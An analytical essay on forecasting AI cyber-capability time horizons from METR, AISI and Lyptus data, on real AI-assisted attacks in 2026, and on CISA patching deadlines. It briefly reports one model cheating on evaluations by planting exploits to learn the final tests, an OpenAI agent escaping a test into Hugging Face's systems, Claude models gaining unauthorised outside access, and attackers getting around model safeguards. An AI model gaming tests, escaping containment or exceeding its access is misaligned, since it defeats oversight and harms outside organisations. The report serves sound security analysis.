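When a model attempts the same task several times, the later attempts mostly repeat the first result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happened 83% of the time. Twelve runs split between two tasks therefore contain much less information than one run on each of twelve tasks.

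The margins of error were wide even before models reached the top of the scale. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is more than two doublings above the bottom, or nearly nine months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

The uncertainty was far greater for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, for example by hiding exploits in interim submissions to discover what the final tests would check. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

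| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

Each scoring method has a defect. A run that METR scores as a failure may come from a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting such runs as successes gives models credit for work they did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the range in the middle row is so wide. At four months per doubling, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress.

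METR considers none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If a planner added that figure to the chart, progress would appear to pause, while the highest figure would show a huge leap. The cheating is also relevant to a security planner because breaking a test system to find the answers is a form of hacking, but it doesn't help the planner decide how many hours to record.

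METR fell back on other evidence to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. This is a sensible way to assess one model, but a forecaster can't count the conclusion as new support for the trend, because METR used the trend to reach it.

It is also hard to forecast when models will reach targets longer than the tasks studied so far. Nguyen and Fithian studied tasks that take people up to 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty rises in the same way for longer ones. If it levels off again, as it did for tasks of between two and 30 minutes, a model that can do a week's work might soon do a month's. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall even while models improve. METR's longer tasks from November 2026 will help to show which is happening.

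Forecasts that extend METR's trend rarely include uncertainty about METR's tasks in their ranges. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extrapolates the trend to estimate when models will reach horizons of a day, a week, a month and a year of human work. It calculates a range for each date by resampling the set of models 10,000 times. The paper acknowledges that these ranges cover variation between models but not uncertainty about the tasks. It also omits models with horizons above 16 hours, where measurements are unreliable. This excludes the strongest models, which may make growth look slower than it is.

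### AISI's cyber trend

Security planners might prefer a trend measured on hacking tasks. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, based on the trend since late 2024. An eightfold rise takes 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second. Planners who had set a deadline in November based on such a rise would have had to bring it forward by most of a year in February.

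Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

AISI's tests cover skills such as breaking into websites and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Its trend uses 80% time horizons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

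AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but the results understate what the new ones can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In longer exercises, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought the models would probably have improved further with more.

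Even with the limit, models come close to the test's maximum score. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Perfect scores can show that a model's horizon is at least several hours, but not how much longer it might be.

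The 4.7-month doubling time did not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over the same period. Both checks suggest that the trend was a fair description of the past, but checks on old data can't show whether new models will follow the trend, and the next two did not.

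AI capabilities can also improve unexpectedly between model launches. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a small, undefended network that no model had finished before, including the version AISI had tested earlier. An authority that reviews its deadlines only when a company launches a new model could miss such an improvement.

### Lyptus and the size of the budget

Lyptus Research, a small group in Sydney, used METR's method in a separate cyber study. Ten professional security experts helped establish how long the tasks take people. The 291 tasks spanned several existing hacking benchmarks, and the models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to models from early 2026.

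According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, reached 50% success on tasks of a little over three hours. Both were above the two fitted lines, as Clark notes, so their horizons were longer than even the faster trend predicted.

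| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Time for an eightfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | Software | About 200 days | 20 months |
| METR, since 2023 | Software | 131 days | 13 months |
| METR, since 2024 | Software | 89 days | 9 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 24 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 14 months |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Cyber | 9.8 months | 29 months |
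| Lyptus, since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 17 months |

Raising the token budget from two million to ten million per task lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. A planner who fears a well-funded attacker should therefore assume a longer starting horizon than one who fears a petty criminal, even if both use the same model and trend.

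Some of that gain may come from how Lyptus ran the comparison. A web summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, describes it as a second run of the tasks the model had failed. A second run gives the model another chance as well as more tokens, so a few of the extra successes could be luck. The effect is probably modest if METR's data are a guide, because repeated attempts in those data usually had the same result.

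A planner also cannot apply the same budget correction to every kind of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares an attack benchmark, Cybench, with a defensive one, BOTS. Higher spending raised success on Cybench, but additional spending and tool use did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS. If this holds more widely, a trend measured on a small budget would understate attackers' abilities more than defenders'.

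Lyptus's tests also have a ceiling. Lyptus founder Sean Peters wrote in a funding request, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, that the models would "certainly" exhaust the tasks if they had larger budgets. He added that people can overstate models' absolute abilities, since attacking a defended company is very different from solving an isolated problem. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, for example, GPT-5.3 Codex did well on single tasks but completed none of the multi-step scenarios.

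Better tests are expensive. Peters put the price of hiring two professionals to test a real company's defences at about $30,000 a week, while the grants for his whole study came to $73,000. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND (2026) also conclude in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the simpler tests are now too easy for AI, and that realistic ones with active defenders cost much more to build. The shortage of long tasks is therefore likely to continue, at least for teams without a government's budget.

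### How earlier forecasts turned out

Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, made a rougher measurement before the Lyptus study. In June 2025 he found a doubling time of about five months and a horizon of only six minutes for the best models. At that rate, the horizon would have doubled twice, to 24 minutes, by April 2026, when Lyptus published a figure of about three hours. The two studies found almost the same doubling time, but the horizon Lyptus reported was nearly eight times as long as Peters's results implied.

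AI progress was probably not the whole reason. The first study gave models a single attempt at each task. It also relied on times from hacking competitions, which record how quickly the fastest team solved a problem, and an ordinary expert would take longer. In comments on his original post, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) agreed that this could be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. A deadline based on the first study would have been far too late, even though the study's growth rate was about right.

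The security forecast published with *AI 2027* has held up better so far, as far as anyone can grade it. For December 2025, Dean forecast a hacking horizon of 50 minutes of work by a team of five. That is about four hours for one person if the team could divide the work perfectly, and 50 minutes if it could not divide the work at all. Lyptus's figure of three hours in early 2026 is within that range, and its figure for the larger budget is above it.

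In the scenario, AI research also runs at twice its normal speed by December 2026. METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration is loosely consistent with this, although METR measured something slightly different. The harder predictions are for 2027 and can't be tested yet.

Lifland and colleagues expect rapid progress, but in August 2026 even they underestimated the speed-up that they recognised in November. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, has found that the median expert on its panel also underestimates progress.

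An earlier survey by the institute suggests how this can happen. It asked economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public to consider several scenarios for 2030. Clark describes the "moderate" scenario as one in which AI does major research and tasks that last several days. The survey closed in February 2026. That May, METR reported that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, on software tasks, measured at a 50% success rate. That is much less than the scenario describes, but part of what it described for 2030 had begun to appear within three months.

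These misses were all in the same direction, which gives planners some reason to lean towards earlier dates. But the record covers little more than a year of unusually fast progress, and forecasts made just before a slowdown would miss in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks resolved forecasts, meaning those whose date has passed and whose outcome is known. Without many of these, nobody can tell whether events a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

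Small changes in the question can also produce large changes in the answers to long-range surveys. In the survey that gave 2047 as the date when machines would be better than people at every task, the date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of the same question can move the median by ten to 15 years. A security authority could therefore get a much earlier or later deadline by choosing a different question.

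### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast of AI progress might speed up that progress, whereas a flood forecast does not make a river rise faster. Sarma and colleagues call this problem reflexivity and list it among the limits of current forecasting.

METR's chart may already have had such effects in both directions. Nguyen and Fithian write that it has presumably convinced many people that investment in AI will pay off. More investment buys more computing power, which can shorten the doubling time. They also write that the chart helped start a campaign for slower AI development, with support from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. If that campaign succeeds, the doubling time will lengthen. A line fitted to past models doesn't show which influence will be stronger.

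Announcing a deadline can change what happens. If banks patch faster because they hear that attackers will soon exploit flaws within hours, the attacks may do little damage. Critics could then call the warning exaggerated, and the authority would struggle to prove that its deadline had prevented the harm. A public target date for secure data centres could also give a foreign state a reason to steal a model before then.

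Faster patching mainly affects forecasts of harm. It does not make the models less capable, so the capability trend stays useful for planning even when the defences work. To account for changes in investment or policy, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate the trend under each scenario. An authority could publish one date for continued investment and another for an agreed slowdown, but it would still have to decide which scenario to plan for.

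### Forecasters who depend on AI companies

People at AI companies can make better-informed forecasts because they know things about upcoming models that outsiders do not. But their companies may also benefit from particular forecasts. A company that is raising money may want investors to expect rapid progress, while one that faces new rules may prefer to look less dangerous. Outsiders therefore cannot correct for bias by adjusting every company forecast in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that other researchers look for faults in influential forecasting models, as happens in climate science and economics.

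It is difficult for an evaluator to be independent of a company that controls its access to a model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve its post. METR says that it did not change its conclusions because of the review, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warns against treating the exercise as formal oversight.

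Critics have also doubted companies' own claims. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to protect critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics said Anthropic was exaggerating. AISI is a government body, so its test results mean that the evidence for Mythos's high scores does not come only from Anthropic. These results do not settle how dangerous Mythos is in practice.

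The groups that measure AI are also less independent of one another than they appear. Lyptus borrowed METR's method, and METR's Joel Becker recommended the two grants that paid for Lyptus's study. Becker judged the work sound and said it compared favourably with AISI's. Nothing suggests that the funding influenced the results. But if measuring AI ability by how long tasks take humans is flawed, METR, AISI and Lyptus could all share the flaw, and agreement between their results would not reveal it.

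### When the direction is enough

Supporters of trend-based deadlines can accept nearly all of these criticisms and reply that the direction is clear. AISI makes this argument about its own results, saying that growth was rapid across every model, method and outside data set it examined, but that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier across several methods, but that the exact dates remain very sensitive to definitions.

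Some of the evidence for the direction of the trend doesn't rely on how long tasks take humans, a weakness the other evidence shares. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the hacking tasks that AISI classes as expert-level. AISI reports that Mythos Preview now succeeds on them 73% of the time, a large change in about a year.

That is enough to justify measures that are worth taking on any timeline, such as faster patching. It also gives an authority reason to review its rules at least once a year, because horizons more than double in that time even at Lyptus's slowest rate.

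The reply is weaker for expensive projects with long lead times. In the earlier worked example, AI's time horizon needed about 3.7 doublings from May 2026 to reach 40 hours. That takes 11 months at METR's fastest rate and three years at Lyptus's slowest. A two-year building project should have started in spring 2025 in the first case, but could wait until spring 2027 in the second. People who agree that the horizon is rising can therefore still disagree about whether to sign the contract this winter. Someone who wants to sign now has to argue that the slow rate is unlikely, or that finishing late would be much worse than finishing early.

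The direction of the trend is even less useful for deciding when to impose measures that slow a company's research for as long as they are in force, such as the strictest controls planned for SL5. A company that imposes them a year before they are needed could lose its lead, but waiting a year too long could allow its model to be stolen. The direction also cannot justify a three-day patching limit over a two-day one, because time horizons do not measure how quickly attackers exploit a new flaw or how quickly agencies can fix it.

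## Does a capability shown in a test mean that the threat has arrived?

The arrival date in the worked example is the day some model can do 40-hour tasks, which doesn't by itself harm anyone. Before a hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted attack, criminals have to get that model or one as good and work out how to use it. The hospital must also have a weakness that the model can exploit, and its defences have to fail. Each step takes time, and an attack can fail at any of them. If the delays add up to years, a deadline calculated from test results alone comes too early.

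### The argument that adoption is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect long delays between advances in AI and their widespread use. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. It distinguishes between better AI methods, products that use those methods, and adoption by people and organisations. A benchmark measures progress in methods and is a poor guide to the other two. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

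Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. Resilience means being able to withstand an attack and recover from it, so it is worth having no matter when the attack comes. They also warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse.

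Narayanan and Kapoor present slow adoption as the median outcome and give no probabilities. A security planner may need to prepare for faster adoption than the median. Someone who thinks being late is much worse than being early could accept their median and still choose a much earlier deadline.

A stronger objection is that attackers face few of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. A criminal can use an agent that fails 95 times in a hundred, as long as each attempt is cheap and nobody traces it, while a hospital cannot use one that corrupts one patient record in a hundred. Attackers may therefore adopt AI sooner than the organisations they attack, in which case slow adoption would mainly hold back defenders. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that defences must not slow down while adversaries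 speed up their attacks.

### What agents did on real networks in 2026

Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology policy programme, reviewed incidents in which AI models broke into outside organisations' systems during their developers' own tests. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test of its ability to exploit software flaws and spent about two and a half days inside the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own cyber tests and found three cases, going back to April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations.

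These incidents show that agents can break into working networks that were not built for testing. They are weaker evidence of what criminals can do, because criminals may not have had models as good as those the laboratories were testing, or as much computing power to run them.

Attackers have also used agents deliberately. Over four days in July, agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (Tom's Hardware) reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel, using two freely available agent frameworks. When one method failed, the system sent another agent to search the internet for an alternative. Researchers at the security company Dream could not determine which model the system ran on.

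Dream called the attack autonomous from end to end, but Taiwan's digital ministry described it as a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The difference matters for forecasting because an attack that still needs skilled people is limited by how many a group can find.

A later campaign shows how much a few people can do with AI agents. From 17 October, a Chinese-linked espionage group known as Vapor Panda used agents to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, and that a human operator stepped in at decision points. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of the targets, fewer than one in twenty, and continued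 operating there. Breaching nine foreign ministries, defence firms or similar organisations in 11 days would still be a good result for the group.

The techniques were familiar. The agent attacked one Greek government body using authentication keys from a 2022 data export, which the organisation had probably never changed. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* cites an outside expert who also saw nothing new in the methods used in the Taiwanese case, and who blamed ordinary failures in how the systems checked identities and handled requests from other software. So far, agents have mainly let attackers try known methods faster and on more targets.

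An attacker who has an AI agent can still fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a lone attacker whose agent chose promising flaws by itself and then failed in all three of its recorded attempts to exploit them. One attempt failed because the vulnerable setting was switched off, and the other two failed because the program required a login. The attacker did better by hand, stealing data through one flaw and running commands through another, but fully compromised none of the intended targets.

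Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Dream found its evidence in an archive that the attackers had left online, a mistake that a more careful group would not have made. But most of these reports come from companies that sell protection and have a commercial reason to publicise alarming cases. None can show how many of these targets the attackers would have breached without AI.

All this falls some way short of the operations that SL5 is meant to stop. In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, researchers define a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" as one that can run an entire campaign of the kind that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Extrapolating from current trends, they think such agents could be feasible before the end of the decade. No public case from 2026 clearly meets that definition.

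### What AISI's simulated attacks leave out

AISI tests whether models can carry out long attacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build with flaws for the model to find. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports each model's average results over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

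GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of AISI's end-to-end attack simulations, after Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested by then, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from such a result whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

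The ranges omit much of what protects a real company. Nobody monitors the network or tries to remove the intruder. The machines lack the defensive software that a well-protected company would run, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It can try an easily detected method, fail and try again, whereas on a guarded network the first failure might end the attack. For the same reason, a model that finishes one run in ten is much less dangerous to a guarded network than one that finishes every time.

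Completing a range is therefore good evidence that a model could get through a poorly defended network on its own, but weak evidence that it could do the same in a well-defended one. The range also begins at first access to the network, so a model that is good at the remaining steps doesn't help an attacker who cannot get that far.

### How long until attackers have an equally good model?

A developer can monitor how customers use a closed model and ban those who misuse it. Neither is possible once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The time between the release of a closed model and an equally capable open-weight one is therefore one estimate of how long defenders have to prepare.

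Epoch AI and AISI have estimated this lag. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, addresses the related question of when China will have models with cyber abilities like those of Mythos.

| Estimate | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 4 months | Open and closed models compared on general ability |
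| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months | Success rates on 70 tasks; GLM-5.2 matched models released 4 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro one released 5 months earlier |
| AISI, simulated networks | Just under 7 months | GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Internal tests |
| CSIS, China | None, or slightly less than a year | What CSIS says "most assessments" suggest |

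AISI's figures are specific to hacking, unlike Epoch AI's, but AISI considers its comparison on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of those networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

AISI also does not claim that open models will catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in four to seven months. Those two models made unusually large gains in April 2026, and a lag of that length would mean open models matched them between August and November. In the summer, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of this work.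 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, about three months after Mythos Preview, so the result is consistent with a lag of four months or more.

CSIS says China's progress is difficult to estimate, and it relies on other people's assessments rather than its own tests. Its range also covers models that China might develop in secret, whereas Epoch AI and AISI can measure only models they can use. CSIS also says in the report that a rival could reasonably be expected to find the flaws that frontier models reveal "within a few months, if not sooner". Its estimate is a reason for urgency, but it is too imprecise to use in a formula.

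Some attackers need not wait for an open model. Just Security reports that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group got around the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it against about thirty targets. Better supporting software can also make up for a weaker model. According to Aspen Digital, the researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of the findings that had made Mythos famous by connecting ordinary commercial models to a suitable set of tools.

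Attackers then have to build the model into their operations, which can be quick. AISI's comparison dates the release of DeepSeek V4-Pro to about April 2026. By June, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), researchers at the security company Hunt.io had found servers on which attackers were using it with Claude Code to rework exploits and write phishing pages. This delay of about two months comes from a single campaign by people who were evidently keen to try new tools, so most criminals probably take longer.

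### Attackers gain first, and small organisations gain last

AI can also find flaws for defenders to fix. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert report from the US National Academies, concludes that attackers are likely to benefit more in the near term, because AI can compress their work into fewer steps. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything, and AI speeds up this work much less.

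In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure important software, Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Aspen Digital. By 22 May, Anthropic had confirmed 1,587 serious ones and told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530, and the maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic has not published the underlying data, but a shortage of people to write and check patches is plausible, since volunteers maintain much of this software.

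Attackers need less time. Aspen Digital cites a tracker in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation is under a day, while the median time to fix flaws in CISA's catalogue has risen from 32 days to 43. These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploit, so they exaggerate the danger from a typical flaw. But for the flaws that matter most, the last two steps between a capability and harm may add almost no delay.

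The National Academies think that the advantage could move to defenders in the longer run. A company can give its AI tools full access to its own network and let them search for weaknesses continuously, while an attacker has to work from outside with partial information. When asked how long the change would take, co-author Nadya Bliss gave no number of years but said that it depends on coordination, investment and incentives (ASU News, *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution*, 2026). *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts, who expected attackers to keep their advantage while the gap gradually narrowed.

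Safeguards can slow defenders down too. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, the safeguards on the closed models it tried blocked its requests to analyse the evidence. Aspen Digital reports that the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. GLM-5.2 helped the company respond, although it also shortens the time for preparation.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain why organisations with few security staff may be worst off. Many have survived with weak defences because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. For example, if an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of earning $10,000, it is worth $500 on average, so a rational criminal wouldn't spend $2,000 of a skilled hacker's time on it. If an agent can make the same attempt for $50, the firm becomes a target even though nothing about it has changed.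 These numbers are invented, but the $50 is close to the cost of one full run of GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated network, which was about $46.

The same firms are badly placed to use AI for defence. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. A firm that struggles to install existing patches gains little from a tool that finds more flaws, and it may have nobody who can tell a real warning from a false one. CSIS thinks small businesses can get some relief by moving their data to large cloud providers, whose defences then cover them. Water and electricity utilities have a harder time, because their old control systems often need custom fixes.

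### Later dates or different measures?

A planner can add these delays to the worked example. With four-month doublings, AI reaches the 40-hour level at the end of July 2027. If an open-weight model follows four to seven months later and attackers need two more months to adopt it, they gain the ability between the end of January and the end of April 2028. The latest start for a six-month project then moves from the end of January 2027 to between the end of July and the end of October 2027. A two-year project should still have started by spring 2026.

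The gap between tests and attacks can therefore justify setting a deadline six to nine months later for some quick measures against criminals who depend on open models. That delay is far shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in general to take. A planner who is worried about a state, or about criminals who trick a closed model, has no good reason to set a later deadline.

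Criminals may have to wait for a model similar to the one tested, but that delay is no reason to relax CISA's patching deadlines, since attackers already exploit the flaws those deadlines cover. The delay also has little bearing on SL5, because a state can try to steal a frontier model as soon as it exists.

The evidence supports changing security measures more than it supports moving deadlines. Attackers in 2026 often got in through old keys and weak login checks, which organisations can fix without knowing when the next model will arrive. On this point, supporters of deadlines can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about resilience. But resilience also takes time to build, so organisations still need to decide when to finish the work.

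Defenders also need to be able to use the time they have. Euro-area banks still had no access to Mythos in July, three months after Anthropic announced it, when most of a four-month lead had gone. Earlier access would give defenders longer to prepare even if the open-weight lag stayed the same, though a small utility would also need people to interpret the results. Setting a deadline for such an organisation's suppliers may achieve more than setting one for the organisation itself, because a cloud provider that patches its servers on time protects thousands of customers who could not have met the deadline themselves.

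## Have earlier security deadlines worked?

A deadline for a cloud provider protects its customers only if the provider meets it. CISA was setting patching deadlines for federal agencies years before AI became a reason to shorten them, and those deadlines offer evidence on how often organisations finish on time. Cryptographers have used forecasts of computing power to choose when to retire encryption methods since about 2000, and their experience is evidence of how dates chosen from technology forecasts turn out.

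### CISA's 2021 patching rule

When CISA started its catalogue of exploited flaws in November 2021, it ordered federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw it listed. CISA's *BOD 22-01* gave them two weeks for flaws identified since the start of 2021 and six months for older ones. To enter the catalogue, a flaw needs an official identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear fix. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not patch a machine in time had to take it off the network.

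The catalogue was a way to focus effort on the flaws attackers were using. They had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, so an agency that tried to fix every severe-looking flaw would spend most of its time on ones that nobody was exploiting. But of the flaws they did use, attackers exploited 42% on the day of disclosure and half within two days, by CISA's own figures. A two-week deadline was therefore too slow to prevent most attacks long before Claude Mythos. It could only limit how long the remaining machines stayed exposed.

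In practice the usual limit soon became longer. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, found that CISA moved mainly to three-week deadlines in early 2022. CISA replaced the rule with Directive 26-04 in June 2026 (*After Cheap Discovery*, 2026).

### Did the rule speed up fixes?

CISA thinks its patching deadlines have worked. SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA's KEV Catalog Initiative* reports the agency's own figures, which show that organisations fixed flaws listed in the catalog an average of nine days faster than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing machines. The number of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. It also fell by 31% among local governments and infrastructure operators, which don't have to meet the deadlines, so some of the federal improvement might have happened without an order.

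The best evidence from outside government comes from Edwards's employer, Bitsight, a security company that scans the internet for vulnerable machines. Edwards studied more than a million organisations and found that they resolved half of the detected cases within 175 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones. They fixed only 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline.

Federal agencies fixed the listed flaws on time at a rate 63% higher than other organisations, a gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations 34.2%. Agencies missed nearly half of these deadlines despite their legal duty to act.

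It is hard to say how much of the gap the rule caused. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws that Bitsight tracks are critical, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones, and organisations hurry to fix critical flaws anyway. Edwards found that organisations fixed listed and unlisted flaws of medium severity at almost the same speed. Large organisations also patch faster than small ones, and many federal agencies are large. In the rule's favour, state and local governments, which do not have to obey CISA, appear to be slow. Edwards did not compare agencies' speed before and after November 2021, and his sample covers only about a fifth of the catalogue. The rule probably helped, but it did not make patching on time normal.

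One reason may be that missing a deadline had few consequences for an agency. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the 2021 rule required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize them for being late.

### Faster work and a growing backlog

The Verizon figures that CISA cited for its new directive mostly cover organisations that were free to treat its catalogue of flaws as advice. CISA's rule binds only about a hundred agencies, while the study covered more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Across those organisations, the share of listed flaws fully fixed fell from 38% to 26% in 2025, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

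Organisations also had more to patch in 2025, when the median organisation faced 16 listed flaws, up from 11. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives more detail from data that his company, Qualys, supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts instances, meaning one flaw on one machine, and the number linked to the catalogue rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. The share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%, even though organisations closed more instances in that time. The percentages work out at roughly 343 million instances closed within four weeks in 2025, nearly 60% more than the 216 million in 2024.

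The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. Verizon's 43-day figure instead measures how long an organisation takes to fully patch a flaw, and a few forgotten machines can make that much longer.

None of this evidence reflects the AI models of 2026. Verizon's data cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). If AI now adds many more exploited flaws to the catalogue, compliance could fall again even if every team works faster, because a patching deadline sets the time allowed for each flaw but doesn't limit the number of flaws.

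Abbasi concludes that extra staff cannot close the gap and that organisations need automated patching. Qualys sells vulnerability-management software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its figures do suggest that putting more effort into the same process has limits. Some organisations do better by patching likely targets before CISA lists them. They closed 63.7 million instances that way in 2025, 30% more than the year before, but these made up a smaller share of all instances, down from 16.6% to 12.1%.

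### The logging deadline that most agencies missed

Agencies did much worse with a deadline for building something new. In 2021 the White House budget office ordered them to keep detailed logs, the records that let investigators work out what an intruder did. It rated logging from tier 0 to tier 3 and told every agency to reach tier 3 by August 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked 23 large civilian agencies. Its report, *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023), found that three had reached tier 3 and 17 were still at tier 0, which means "not effective".

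The agencies that missed the deadline blamed a lack of staff, technical difficulties and poor sharing of information about threats. FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards* names the three that met it as the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited internal work that had begun before the order. Two years was apparently not long enough for an agency starting from nothing.

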